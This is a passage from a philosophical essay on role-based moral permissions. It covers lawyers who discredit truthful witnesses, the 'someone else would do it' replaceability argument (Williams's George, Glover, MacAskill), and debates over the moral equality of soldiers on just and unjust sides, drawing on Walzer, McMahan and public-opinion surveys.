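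Wu argues that the traditional role fits within Ross's account of ordinary morality, since a lawyer who keeps her promise to a client fulfills one of his basic duties. But the traditional role also requires her not to weigh the morality of lawful tactics, and nothing in Ross's list of duties allows that. If no duty always overrides the others, she has to weigh her promise against the harm to each witness, and sometimes the witness's claim will be stronger.

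### What an institution may allow and what a person may do

Applbaum thinks defenders of adversary institutions keep confusing what the people who design an institution may allow with what the people who work in it may do. It may be good for a society to contain many conflicting beliefs, but that gives nobody a reason to adopt a false one or to spread information she thinks is false. Similarly, a judge has good reason to allow hard questions about a witness's past, because she can't tell which witnesses are lying, and a rule that protected the honest ones would protect the liars too. The lawyer in our trials can tell, so the judge's reason doesn't apply to her.

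Someone defending the lawyer might say that the system aims at justice and that the harm to witnesses is only a side effect. Many philosophers think harm is easier to justify as a side effect than as a means. If the clerk loses a day's wages by coming to court, that is a side effect, since the trial would go just as well if her employer paid her. But the lawyer's plan fails unless the jury wrongly disbelieves the clerk. Applbaum denies that an institution's good aims can turn this kind of harm into an accident. "Invisible hands don't violate people," he writes, "people violate people." The clerk's humiliation could be a side effect, since the lawyer might not need it, but the plan does require deceiving the jurors.

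Applbaum thinks such violations of a person can be permissible if they pass his test of reasonable acceptance, which requires reasons that each burdened person, if reasonable, would accept. To show that a violation can pass this test, he distinguishes violating a person from violating her right not to be violated. Breaking a right to show that rights are inviolable would be contradictory, but he thinks inviolability belongs to persons, and respect for persons might occasionally require breaking a right.

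He gives two examples of when this could happen. First, a constraint against violating people may defeat itself. Suppose passengers on a sinking ferry panic and start crushing each other on the stairs. If the crew refuse on principle to push anyone back, more people will suffer force, and worse force, than if the crew push a few. Even a passenger who gets pushed could understand why. Second, a constraint may be Pareto-inferior, meaning that breaking it would make someone better off and nobody worse off. When Jim shoots one of the dictator's twenty prisoners, nineteen survive who would have died, and the one he shoots would have died anyway.

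Applbaum thinks the adversary professions typically don't meet such conditions, and our two witnesses' cases don't seem to be exceptions. Both witnesses would have kept their reputations if the lawyers had left them alone.

### The neighbour and the clerk

Few of these writers discussed trials exactly like the two imagined here, so some of the verdicts below are inferences from their theories.

| View | Attack on the neighbour (murder) | Attack on the clerk (commercial suit) |
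|---|---|---|
| Fried | Loyalty favours it, but it is probably a personal wrong | The same |
| Freedman | The lawyer's duty | Probably permitted, though she must answer for taking the client |
| Pepper | Permitted if lawful, ideally after moral dialogue | The same |
| Wendel | Probably permitted, with a moral remainder | Probably wrong, because the company has no entitlement to protect |
| Luban | Usually permitted | Wrong |
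| Simon | Wrong unless it prevents a gravely unjust punishment | Wrong |
| Wu, following Ross | Depends on how the duties weigh | Probably wrong |
| Applbaum | Wrong unless the neighbour could reasonably accept it | Wrong |

The case against the lawyer in the commercial suit is strong. It is hard to see why the clerk would have chosen this system before she knew her place in it, since a practice of discrediting honest witnesses in such suits makes contracts harder for everyone to enforce and helps mainly those who break them.

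The same argument is stronger in the neighbour's case, because she might one day be falsely charged with murder herself. She could reasonably accept hard questions from a lawyer who didn't know whether she was telling the truth, because innocent people need lawyers who will ask them. She would need a further reason to accept an attack from a lawyer who knew she was telling the truth. The only good one is Freedman's point about confidences. If guilty clients learned that confessing would weaken their defence, innocent ones might also start hiding things, including facts that could have saved them.

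This claim about how clients behave could be true. The years in which the ABA's standards forbade the tactic might have tested it, but those standards were only guidance, and probably few defendants had heard of them. It also matters how much a client would lose by confiding. A lawyer who won't call the neighbour a liar can still keep the client's secret, challenge the other evidence and argue that one sighting outside a flat doesn't prove murder beyond reasonable doubt. An innocent client would have little to fear from the restriction if it applied only when the lawyer knew her client was guilty.

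So the legal system's value justifies defending the murderer and making the state prove its case against him. It probably doesn't justify persuading the jury that the neighbour is a liar, unless someone can show that innocent defendants would be less safe if lawyers refused to do it.

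## Whether it matters that someone else would do the harm

The lawyer defending the murderer can also argue that if she refuses to attack the neighbour, her client may find a lawyer who will, and the neighbour will end up looking like a liar anyway. People in many roles argue like this, including arms exporters, executioners like Sanson, and the heads of competing AI companies. They are often right that a replacement is available, so it isn't enough to tell them that they are fooling themselves.

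Applbaum separates two versions of the argument, using the example of a campaign strategist who smears an opponent. In "No Difference", she says that if she doesn't slander the opponent and deceive the voters, someone else will. In "Self-Defeat", she says someone else will do it even more viciously. Applbaum thinks No Difference may be true but doesn't justify much. He thinks Self-Defeat would justify a lot if it were true, but that it isn't.

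Self-Defeat is the stronger argument because it gives the opponent a reason to want this strategist in the job. If someone is going to smear him anyway, her smear would be milder, so resigning to spare him would leave him worse off. No Difference shows only that her refusal wouldn't protect him. She still needs a reason to go ahead, and often her fee is the only one left.

But Self-Defeat is true less often, because it requires that the successor would be worse and that the strategist stays milder than the successor would have been. It also fits badly with jobs that leave little discretion. Sanson could plausibly have said that the same people would die whoever worked the guillotine, but that means he couldn't say they would fare worse under someone else.

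### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man says he isn't keen on them either, but that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

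The older chemist is using Self-Defeat. Williams thinks a utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on everyone's welfare, would have to say George should obviously take the job. He objects that this leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". On the utilitarian view, people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams calls negative responsibility.

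He explains the objection through Jim, who can save nineteen prisoners by shooting one. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim would then have failed to prevent nineteen deaths, but he wouldn't have made Pedro shoot. If the captain claimed that Jim's refusal had left him no alternative, he would be lying. Similarly, the zealous chemist would decide for himself how hard to push the research.

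This helps George if he wants to refuse the job, but counts against him if he takes it. If the other chemist would be responsible for what he did in the laboratory, then George would be responsible for what he himself did there.

Williams is mainly concerned with George's integrity, meaning roughly that he should be able to act on his deepest commitments. But he remarks that the prisoners rightly don't care about Jim's integrity. The people George's weapons might kill presumably don't care about his either, and would just want the research to go slowly. The philosopher William MacAskill (2013) points out in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* that Williams thought the utilitarian was "probably right" about Jim.

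George's case is harder to settle than Jim's. The prisoners are begging Jim to accept, and he can see the soldiers who will otherwise shoot them. George can't ask the people he might harm, and he has only the older chemist's word for what the other candidate would do. Schummer (2018), in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, finds such research wrong by both utilitarian and deontological standards. George already thinks it is wrong, so this finding doesn't settle what he should do if the research will continue without him.

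### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover defended a consequentialist answer in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). He noted that the weapons scientist's argument would also defend a hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber, since someone will always take those jobs. Most people would not take the argument seriously in those cases, but he thought it was very hard to refute, especially for people who judge acts by their consequences.

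Glover first distinguishes the argument that someone else would do the harm from the claim that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes that he has harmed no one, though the villagers have again lost their lunch. Glover concludes, on what he calls the principle of divisibility, that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm.

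This is a good answer to an employee who says his contribution to a large company's pollution is too small to notice, but not to one who says he is replaceable. If another bandit were waiting to take the place of anyone who stayed home, staying home would save no beans.

Asking what would happen if everyone did the same does not help much either. David Lyons argued that this question has to include all the relevant facts. George would have to ask what would happen if every chemist took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. The research would go on much as before, as it would if only George did this.

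Glover thinks side effects provide a better reply. A chemist who refuses might find more useful work. If he gives moral reasons for refusing, he may slightly change what his colleagues think of weapons research, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works as slowly as he can without being sacked, he will have to deceive people constantly, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover also describes "spirals", in which a side effect reinforces itself. When people abandon a currency, for example, others lose confidence and abandon it too. If refusals spread in this way, the laboratory could eventually run out of replacements.

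But side effects won't always favour refusing. An obscure chemist with a large family might have little influence on anyone and no other work to turn to. In such a case, Glover thinks we should accept the argument, because a person who refuses at other people's expense gives too much weight to his own virtue. He adds that it may sometimes be better not to publicise this conclusion. That may be consistent for a consequentialist, but it would be awkward for someone who thinks he owes his victims a justification, because he can't give them a reason that he has to keep secret from them.

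### What the victim can still complain about

A rights-based reply starts from the victim's complaint. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, notes in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* that on most non-consequentialist theories it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot him anyway. Suppose two thieves independently plan to rob the same flat tonight. The first to arrive tells the owner that the other would have taken everything if he hadn't. If that made his theft permissible, it would equally have permitted the other's, so the owner would lose everything whichever thief came, and neither would have wronged her.

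Glover would object that this relies on a doubtful distinction between doing harm and letting it happen. If Jim refuses to shoot, the prisoner he would have shot still dies. But someone who believes in rights doesn't have to tell Jim to refuse, because the prisoners are asking him to shoot and people can waive their rights. They can therefore accept Self-Defeat where the victims would choose the milder harm. This reasoning doesn't extend to No Difference, where the victims would gain nothing by consenting.

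MacAskill argues that something similar can be true of ordinary careers. He imagines Sophie, who could work as an engineer for an oil company and give much of her salary to effective charities. If she refuses, someone else will do the same work and probably keep the money. He says that as long as she causes no more emissions than her replacement would have, she makes nobody worse off and some people better off. But he admits that a replacement doesn't always harm the same people. A trader who speculates on wheat will make different trades than her replacement would, so some of the people she harms would not have been harmed if she had not taken the job.

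MacAskill thinks the trader's job can still be justified if the harm is an unintended side effect and she either reduces it or does far more good with her money. He doesn't extend this to hit men or concentration camp guards, although they are replaceable too, so replaceability can't be enough by itself. He later took a more cautious view, writing in the abstract of *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (2017) that people who take jobs that directly do serious harm are nearly always making a mistake, even when the good they expect to do looks larger than the harm.

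Each person in an industry such as mortgage securitisation could perhaps say that someone else would have done the same harm in their place, but the industry as a whole couldn't. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog quotes a Wall Street veteran named Allen, who asks how much everyone in that business would have to give to charity to undo the harm they caused, and answers, "More than they have ever made."

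### An illustrative calculation

Being replaceable also reduces the difference people make in useful jobs. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, MacAskill counts her as adding one. The same subtraction works for harm. Here is a calculation for George, with invented numbers.

Suppose that George's research would do 80 points of harm. If he refuses the job, there is a 90 per cent chance that the laboratory will hire someone else whose research would do 100 points. Otherwise the post stays empty and there is no harm. If George takes the job, the chemist he displaces might join another weapons laboratory, or a foreign laboratory might hire more staff to keep up. Suppose these effects add 5 points.

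If George accepts, the total is 80 + 5 = 85 points. If he refuses, the expected total is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so he does slightly less harm by accepting. In general, accepting reduces harm only if

*p* × *s* > *h* + *e*

where *p* is the chance of being replaced, *s* is the harm a successor would do, *h* is the harm George would do, and *e* is the effect of one more entrant on the harm that others do.

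| Case | *p* | *s* | *h* | *e* | Harm if he accepts | Harm if he refuses | Less harm if he |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 90% | 100 | 80 | 5 | 85 | 90 | accepts |
| Replacement less likely | 80% | 100 | 80 | 5 | 85 | 80 | refuses |
| Milder successor | 90% | 90 | 80 | 5 | 85 | 81 | refuses |
| Larger effect on others | 90% | 100 | 80 | 15 | 95 | 90 | refuses |
| George works harder than planned | 90% | 100 | 90 | 5 | 95 | 90 | refuses |
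| Pure No Difference | 100% | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | (no difference) |

A modest change in any one of the four numbers reverses the answer. The last row shows the conditions needed for No Difference to hold exactly. If George would do as much harm as his successor, then any chance that the post stays empty, or any extra harm from his joining, is a reason to refuse. George could also reduce the harm others do, for instance by making his colleagues more cautious, which would strengthen the case for accepting.

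George is unlikely to know these numbers. He knows how hard he means to work, but not what his managers will demand in five years. 80,000 Hours calls the typical importance of replaceability "highly uncertain" and suggests asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you. That is sensible, since the laboratory knows who else applied, but an employer who wants to hire George has a motive to tell him that the other candidate would be much more zealous. Hardly anyone can estimate the effect on other laboratories, and the people at risk usually can't check any of this.

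Williams complained that utilitarians accept very shaky predictions about remote effects when these support the conventional moral answer. His complaint applies to some of the side effects Glover describes, but the older chemist's predictions may be just as shaky. Even if George can't tell which row of the table describes his situation, he knows that he would be helping to develop chemical weapons.

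### Permissions that come from circumstances

If the numbers do favour accepting the job and the potential victims would agree, George may be permitted to take it, but not because of his role. He and the zealous chemist would have the same post under the same rules, but the argument would justify only George in taking it. Jim, who has arrived in the town by accident while on a botanical expedition, has no role at all. If he may shoot a prisoner to save the others, so may anyone else who gets the same offer.

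A defender of roles might reply that only someone inside the laboratory can slow its research. That is true, but it shows only that the job gives George an opportunity. An impostor who got the job with a forged degree could slow the research just as well and would have the same justification for being there.

Oskar Schindler, whom MacAskill discusses, ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. If he was justified, it was partly because he did the job badly by the Nazis' standards. An industrialist in the same position who fully met those standards would have had a weaker defence. Self-Defeat often works like this, because doing less harm than a successor tends to mean doing less than the role demands.

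The permission also lasts only as long as the circumstances that justify it. If a gentler candidate applies for George's job, George should be willing to step aside. If he isn't, or if he works as hard as the other man would have, he needs a different justification.

The best reply in defense of role-based permissions is that nobody can compare themselves with their likely replacement before every act. A prison is better with humane officers, and they might all resign if they had to justify each locked door this way. So perhaps the role should give them a standing permission. This is a good reason for humane people to stay in prison work. But cruel officers have the same role, and a permission that also covered them would have to rest on the value of prisons, not on who would replace whom.

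The lawyer in the murder trial has a similar problem. To rely on Self-Defeat, she would have to attack the neighbour more gently than another lawyer would, even if a harsher attack might help her client. Brougham's advocate could never agree to that. And her client would have trouble replacing her if other lawyers generally refused to discredit witnesses they knew to be truthful, as the ABA's standards once asked them to. So the profession can't defend its practice by saying that someone else would do the harm, even though a single lawyer may be able to say so truthfully.

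## Whether soldiers on both sides may kill

Soldiers claim that their role lets them kill, much as lawyers claim that theirs lets them ruin a witness's reputation. In *Reduced Legal Equality of Combatants in War*, Philipp Gisbertz-Astolfi imagines a German and a Polish soldier fighting each other after Germany invades Poland in the Second World War. He thinks the Polish soldier surely has a right to kill the German in defence of himself and others, but it is much less clear whether the German has a right to kill the Polish soldier.

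Most people through history have thought that soldiers on both sides of a war have the same right to kill each other, whichever side's cause is just. This doctrine is called the moral equality of combatants. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), the political scientist Scott Sagan explained how it fits into the traditional rules of war. Politicians answer for breaking the rules on going to war, and soldiers answer for breaking the rules on fighting. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers but may never deliberately kill civilians or prisoners.

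If the doctrine is true, it is probably the clearest case of a role-based permission. The German would be a murderer if he crossed the border on his own initiative and shot the same man.

### Walzer's case for equality

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) gives the best-known modern defence of the view that soldiers on both sides may kill. Walzer starts from everyone's right not to be attacked. He says that people who bear arms lose this right "because they pose a danger to other people" (quoted in Jeff McMahan's *On the Moral Equality of Combatants*, 2006). The German and the Pole endanger each other, so each may shoot.

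Walzer adds that soldiers seldom choose their wars. If they fight without freedom, he writes, "their war is not their crime", because soldiers on both sides are equally unfree. They also know little about why they are fighting beyond what their government tells them, and most believe they are defending their country.

Walzer therefore separates the justice of a war from the way soldiers fight it. Open University's *The moral equality of combatants* quotes him as calling the two "logically independent", so an army can fight a just war unjustly or an unjust war by the rules. One of his examples is Erwin Rommel, a general who served Hitler in a war of aggression but burned Hitler's 1942 order to kill enemy commandos even if they surrendered. Walzer thought we blame Hitler for the aggression and can still say that Rommel fought honourably.

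McMahan rejects the doctrine but warns against caricaturing it. The doctrine is only that the injustice of a soldier's war is not in itself a reason to think he acts wrongly by fighting. A soldier who obeys the rules may still act wrongly for another reason, such as killing for pleasure.

### The robber and the guard

People are liable to harm when they have lost, through their own conduct, the right not to be harmed in a certain way. Outside war, people don't become liable to be killed just by threatening someone. *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* points out that Walzer himself gave an example that shows this, in which a thief robbing a bank shoots a guard who is reaching for his gun. The guard was a threat to the thief, but Walzer agreed that the thief couldn't plead self-defence, because he had no right to rob the bank.

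McMahan thinks the same is true of a soldier who defends his country against an unjust attack. In discussions of war, "innocent" often means "civilian", but Walzer also used it for anyone who has done nothing to lose their rights. The Polish soldier is innocent in that sense, so the German kills innocent people even if he never harms a civilian. Most of us think it is normally wrong to kill an innocent person even for a good end, so it is hard to see how a bad end could make it permissible.

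The result is similar if we remove the role and keep everything else the same. Suppose three hundred armed men with no government behind them cross a border to seize an oilfield, and shoot the guards who resist. Hardly anyone would say that the men and the guards had an equal right to kill. If a government puts the same men in uniform and sends them to do the same thing, the guards have done no more to lose their rights than they had in the first case.

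Walzer answers that war, unlike a series of robberies, is "a coercively collectivizing enterprise", which makes it impossible to give each person's moral standing the attention we would like. He is right that a soldier under fire can't investigate the man shooting at him, and that may be a good reason for the Pole to treat all the invaders alike. But it doesn't explain how the Pole lost his own right to life, when all he did was let his country arm him against an invasion.

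### Boxers, gladiators and soldiers who don't know

Walzer also wrote that when soldiers fight freely and choose each other as enemies, their war rests on consent, which would make it something like a boxing match. But McMahan thinks it is absurd to suppose that people forced to fight by an invasion have agreed to let the invaders kill them. He also doubts that consent alone would make killing permissible, since it is generally wrong to kill a willing opponent in a duel.

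A German victory would also harm millions of Poles who never fought. They would live under occupation, and no soldier could consent to that for them. McMahan makes the point with two mercenary armies fighting over a piece of territory. Perhaps none of the mercenaries wrongs another by killing him, but each still acts wrongly by helping to impose an unjust ruler on the people who live there.

McMahan finds a better analogy for Walzer's "shared servitude" in the Roman arena. If the guards will execute both gladiators unless they fight, but will spare the winner, each has a better chance of living if both fight. McMahan accepts that each may try to kill the other, and that the loser is wronged only by the people who forced them into the arena. But armies almost never threaten to kill everyone who refuses to fight, so it is almost never true that more soldiers on both sides will survive if they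 all fight. The closest modern parallel he finds is a battle between units of child soldiers, often drugged by their adult captors.

Ordinary duress is different. A man ordered at gunpoint to kill a stranger doesn't gain a right to kill her, just as a failing kidney wouldn't give him a right to hers. The threat may excuse him, and a more severe threat excuses more, but the stranger has done nothing to lose her rights and may defend herself. A German conscript threatened with prison or a firing squad faces a terrible choice, but the Pole he shoots still has a complaint against him.

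Ignorance seems more promising, because someone who reasonably believes he is defending his country appears to be doing the best he can. McMahan is willing to suppose that a person acts permissibly if his false belief is reasonable and his act would be right if the belief were true. But he warns that this view could also permit a suicide bombing by an uneducated teenage boy who reasonably trusts the parents and religious leaders telling him to carry it out. The permission would also be weak, because a mistake can't give anyone a right that others have a duty to respect.

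McMahan doesn't think soldiers' belief in their cause is usually reasonable. A soldier is deciding whether to kill people he has never met, so he ought to investigate and think hard first. He should know that governments lie about wars. He can also work out that most soldiers in history fought without a just cause, since wars in which neither side had one are probably more common than wars in which both did. If he is fighting in a foreign country that hasn't invaded anyone, and the local people hide his enemies, he can't reasonably ignore this evidence against his own side.

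This may be too demanding for a nineteen-year-old soldier whose government controls the newspapers. But Walzer's doctrine also covers an officer who knows that his war is unjust, and the young soldier's ignorance and fear can't give that officer permission. A civilian who had been told the same lies would have the same excuse, so the excuse doesn't come from being a soldier.

In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, a soldier says before Agincourt that if the King's cause is wrong, "our obedience to the King wipes the crime of it out of us". McMahan notices that the soldier speaks of the crime, not the guilt. The soldier is claiming to do no wrong at all, and fear or ignorance cannot make that true. David Estlund and Massimo Renzo have debated whether an order from a legitimate government could.

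### Enlistment, and a contract between states

Thomas Hurka defends the moral equality of soldiers by arguing that volunteers on both sides freely take on a status that makes them permissible targets in war. They may not consent to a particular invasion, but they chose to join an army, knowing that soldiers kill each other and not knowing whether their next war would be just.

Placing the agreement in peacetime avoids the absurdity of supposing that the Polish soldier agreed to the invasion in September 1939. But it is doubtful that he agreed in peacetime to let invaders kill him. He knew that they might, but expecting harm isn't agreeing to it. The argument is also hard to extend to conscripts. Even where it works, it removes only the objection that the enemy soldier wrongs the man he kills. The people whom an enemy victory would put under foreign rule could still object.

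Yitzhak Benbaji's *A Defense of the Traditional War Convention* (2008) makes a more ambitious attempt to show that soldiers on both sides may kill. Benbaji calls McMahan's criticism of Walzer accurate and powerful, and he accepts that the need to survive doesn't give one person a right to kill another. But he argues that people can give up their natural right not to be killed in this way under rules that benefit everyone. He and Daniel Statman developed the idea in *War by Agreement* (2019). States don't know which wars they will have to fight, and every state wants an army that will defend it without delay. So they have reason to accept rules under which soldiers obey orders to fight and leave the justice of the war to their governments. By taking up their role under these publicly known rules, soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers in exchange for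 the freedom to attack them.

McMahan had already considered a version of this argument in which soldiers agree to such rules in advance. He thinks they would do better to choose a rule requiring them to find out whether their war is just, and to fight only if they reasonably believe it is. If they followed this rule, there would be fewer unjust wars and fewer soldiers would die.

A contractarian can reply that aggressors would ignore McMahan's rule, while decent armies would waste time arguing about it. This is a serious worry, since a country that hesitates may lose its freedom in a week. But McMahan doubts that soldiers hesitate much when someone invades their homeland. He also sees no sign that the Israeli soldiers who refused to serve in Lebanon in 1982, or those who refused to serve in the Occupied Territories twenty years later, made Israel less able to defend itself.

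The contract also may not be fair to everyone. A large state that often sends troops abroad gains a lot from a rule that permits soldiers to fight in unjust wars. A small state that will never invade anybody gains much less. It benefits if invaders spare its civilians and prisoners, but it could have those protections without granting the invaders a right to kill its soldiers. Benbaji and Statman would say that it also needs a reliable army. It does need its own soldiers to obey, but it would be better off if an aggressor's soldiers refused.

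### How responsible a soldier must be

Seth Lazar's objection to McMahan concerns the soldiers on the just side. If threatening someone isn't enough to make a person liable to be killed, something else has to explain why the Pole may kill the German. McMahan says that the German is morally responsible for an unjust threat. Lazar asks how much responsibility a person must bear to be liable to be killed.

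Suppose even a very small contribution to Germany's invasion of Poland makes a person liable to be killed. Then nearly every German soldier is liable, including a frightened conscript who fires over the enemy's heads. But many civilians contribute at least as much as he does, such as an engineer who improves a bomb sight or a journalist who persuades the public to support the invasion. They would also be liable, so the Poles might be permitted to kill far more civilians than almost anyone thinks acceptable.

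Suppose instead that people lose their right to life only if they bear a lot of responsibility. Most civilians then keep that right, but so do the conscript and many others who believed what their government told them or did nothing important. The Pole can't tell which of his attackers have lost the right. He would have to expect to kill many who had kept it, and it would be hard for anyone to fight even a just war permissibly. Lazar argues that McMahan has to choose between something close to pacifism and a frightening permission to kill civilians.

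McMahan accepts that some civilians can in principle be liable to attack. But in the symposium on his book *Killing in War* that includes Gerald Lang's *Excuses for the Moral Equality of Combatants*, he says that his view very rarely licenses attacking them deliberately. One reason is that such attacks may achieve little. Killing the journalist after the invasion has begun would probably not stop a single tank, while killing the conscript might at least stop him from shooting. This reason is weaker in the case of the engineer, whose death could delay a weapon that would kill hundreds of people.

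Lazar's dilemma is a real problem, but it does little to help the soldier on the unjust side. If the frightened conscript hasn't lost his right to life, the Pole needs another justification for killing him, perhaps that it prevents a much greater evil. The conscript still has no justification for killing the Pole. Some philosophers conclude that blameless soldiers on both sides can sometimes have the same moral status because neither is liable to be killed, which is nearly the opposite of having an equal right to kill.

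### Why the law might treat them alike

International law doesn't make it a crime for an ordinary soldier to take part in an unjust war. Even McMahan has accepted that the law should treat both sides alike for now. Almost every government says its own war is just, and no court can decide the matter while the fighting goes on. If the law punished soldiers merely for fighting on the unjust side, each army would feel entitled to punish its prisoners. Invading soldiers who expected to be executed anyway would also have less reason to surrender or to spare civilians.

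These are good reasons for giving soldiers who follow the rules legal immunity, but not for thinking they were permitted to kill. The law could even deny soldiers the right to kill for an unjust cause and still exempt them from prosecution for it.

A survey experiment that Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2019 gives some evidence about what might happen without equal treatment. According to Stanford News' *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers*, a representative sample of 750 American adults each read one of five invented news stories about two countries, Eastland and Westria. In the first, Eastland's volunteer army invaded Westria without provocation, seized its two largest oilfields and killed 500 soldiers at a military base. In the second, the volunteers carried out the same attack on the base in response to a Westrian invasion. The third repeated the unprovoked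 invasion, but Eastland's soldiers were unwilling conscripts. The last two repeated the first two, except that the soldiers also executed unarmed civilians, mostly the wives and children of Westrian soldiers.

When the war was defensive, 62.8 per cent of respondents said that the soldiers who attacked the base had acted ethically, but only 22 per cent said so when the war was aggressive. When soldiers in the aggressive war committed no massacre, 56.9 per cent thought prison terms for them were justified and 40.6 per cent thought execution was, although they had done nothing except fight. When they did commit a massacre, the figures rose to 73.1 and 49.6 per cent. But when soldiers committed the massacre in a defensive war, about half of the respondents were willing to let it go unpunished.

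McMahan's *Extremism and Confusion in American Views about the Ethics of War* examines these answers. More than two-thirds of respondents denied that the soldiers in the aggressive war were justified in killing Westrians who would otherwise have killed them, which is close to his own view of the robber and the guard. Respondents were slightly more likely to say that the conscripts had acted unethically than that the volunteers had, yet only about half as many would execute the conscripts (21.8 per cent, according to Stanford News). McMahan points out that this makes sense if respondents thought the conscripts had done wrong but had an excuse.

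He found much of the rest confused or alarming. One person in eight thought a state could be justified in waging a war of unprovoked aggression. In a later survey by Sagan and Valentino, almost three-quarters agreed that ethics don't apply in war. The questions about punishment also concerned a large group of soldiers. Most of them presumably had no part in the massacre, so many respondents seem to have accepted collective punishment.

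Walzer thought people might answer differently if the researchers first asked how they would want an enemy to treat their own country's soldiers. Sagan agreed in the Carnegie Council interview that they probably would, but said a reminder of enemy atrocities could push them the other way. Robert Keohane, in *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019), wanted other researchers to repeat the survey before anyone drew broad conclusions from it. With 750 people and five stories, each story probably had only about 150 readers, so small differences mean little, but the difference between 62.8 and 22 per cent is too large to dismiss for that reason.

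Just Security's *Do Moral Judgments of War Support the Principle of Combatant Equality* reports a similar pattern in a separate set of psychology experiments. More than half the participants accepted combatant equality when the researchers explained it to them. But when they judged particular acts, such as shooting an enemy who was running away, most were more lenient towards soldiers on the just side. It made no difference whether the soldier was obeying an order, which is some evidence against Walzer's idea that people see both sides as servants. The gap shrank in stories where the soldiers on both sides opposed and had protested against their country's war.

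That last result suggests that participants were partly judging the soldier's character. A soldier who thinks his country's aggression is wrong may be more decent than one who cheers for it, but if he kills the defenders anyway, his act is harder to excuse because he can't plead that he thought the war was just.

This bears on what the law should say, though it doesn't show whether equality is true, since most people could be wrong about it. Sagan and Valentino fear that writing McMahan's principles into the laws of war would encourage people who already think that a just cause excuses killing civilians. Sagan told the Carnegie Council that 41 per cent of Americans supported President Trump's pardons of soldiers in war crimes cases. McMahan's theory does not support a massacre by either side, but many people might remember only that it gives the just side more rights.

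### Civilians

Soldiers have joined an army or let a government put them in one. A child who lives beside a railway bridge has done neither, so she is fully an outsider. If a soldier has permission to kill her, that permission can't come from enlistment or the gladiators' bargain.

The rules of war treat her death differently depending on whether the soldiers intend it. They may not bomb her house to frighten her parents into demanding peace, but they may sometimes bomb the bridge knowing that the explosion will probably kill her, if the bridge is a military target and the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive compared with the military advantage. Walzer thought that soldiers must also try to avoid such deaths, even at some risk to themselves.

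Her death would be a means in the first case and a side effect in the second, since destroying the bridge would work just as well if she were away. This distinction may not comfort her parents, but it explains why the pilot needs a strong reason to bomb the bridge and why he should, if possible, wait until she has gone to school.

A pilot defending his country against an unjust invasion may have such a reason. If the bridge carries the invaders' supplies, destroying it could save many people from death or occupation. It is uncertain whether the child would have to accept that reason if she could consider it, but he can at least tell her what good he was trying to do and how many other people needed it.

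A pilot on the invading side can't say this. The rule requires him to weigh her death against the military advantage, which for him is a faster conquest. McMahan argues that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause generally can't meet the proportionality requirement, because success in their cause isn't a good that could outweigh an innocent person's death. Similarly, a robber who accidentally runs over a pedestrian can't defend himself by citing the amount of money in the bank.

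The contract between states doesn't show that the invading pilot may kill civilians, even if he obeys the rule on proportionality. Civilians everywhere are safer if all armies avoid excessive harm to them, so they would certainly want both sides to limit the harm they cause. But they can want this without agreeing that the invader may cause harm up to the limit. Similarly, a pedestrian wants a getaway driver to keep to the speed limit near a school, but she doesn't thereby agree that he may drive through on his way from a robbery. If he hits her at a lawful speed, he still wrongs her. It is very important that the pilot obey the rule on proportionality, because he does less wrong than if he ignored it.

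In practice, the attackers usually do the weighing, and they may do it badly. Sagan and Valentino's earlier study, *Not Just a War Theory*, found that Americans were less willing to cause unintended civilian deaths abroad when the target mattered less. Most were also willing to risk some American soldiers to save more foreign civilians, though their judgments were heavily biased towards protecting the soldiers. In a 2017 study that Sagan described to the Carnegie Council, 60 per cent of respondents supported dropping a nuclear bomb on Iran to avoid an invasion in which 20,000 Americans would die, whether the bomb would kill 100,000 people or two million.

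Another possible source of error is assuming that unidentified bystanders are enemies. Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* (2024) reports five studies in which Scott Danielson and colleagues gave 2,204 participants a dilemma about a military pilot. Participants were more willing to sacrifice bystanders they couldn't identify, apparently because they made this assumption. Trained pilots might do better. But someone who assumes this can believe he is following the rule on proportionality while leaving most of the people he kills out of the calculation.

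Soldiers on the unjust side may sometimes use force. If soldiers defending Westria began to massacre Eastland's civilians, an Eastland soldier could surely shoot to stop them. He might also be permitted to take a small risk of accidentally killing one of forty villagers if that were the only way to save them. But as with Jim and the prisoners, the permission would come from the circumstances, not from his role.

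Something like this happened at My Lai in 1968, in a war that McMahan, among others, considers unjust. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw American soldiers killing Vietnamese villagers who were outsiders to the fight. According to Sagan, Thompson put his helicopter between the soldiers and the villagers and told his gunner to fire on the Americans if they kept shooting.

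## Whether a legitimate government can license its soldiers to fight an unjust war

Nothing the Polish soldier had done or agreed to gave the German soldier in Poland permission to kill. The German soldier might still say that his government had the right to decide whether to fight, and that he had a duty to obey it. That argument is hopeless for one of Hitler's soldiers, but it is stronger for a soldier whose democratic government debated the war honestly and made a mistake. If such a government's order can make killing permissible, then a role can carry something close to the permission Brougham claimed, to harm people who never accepted its rules and have done nothing to lose their rights.

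### The jailer who knows better

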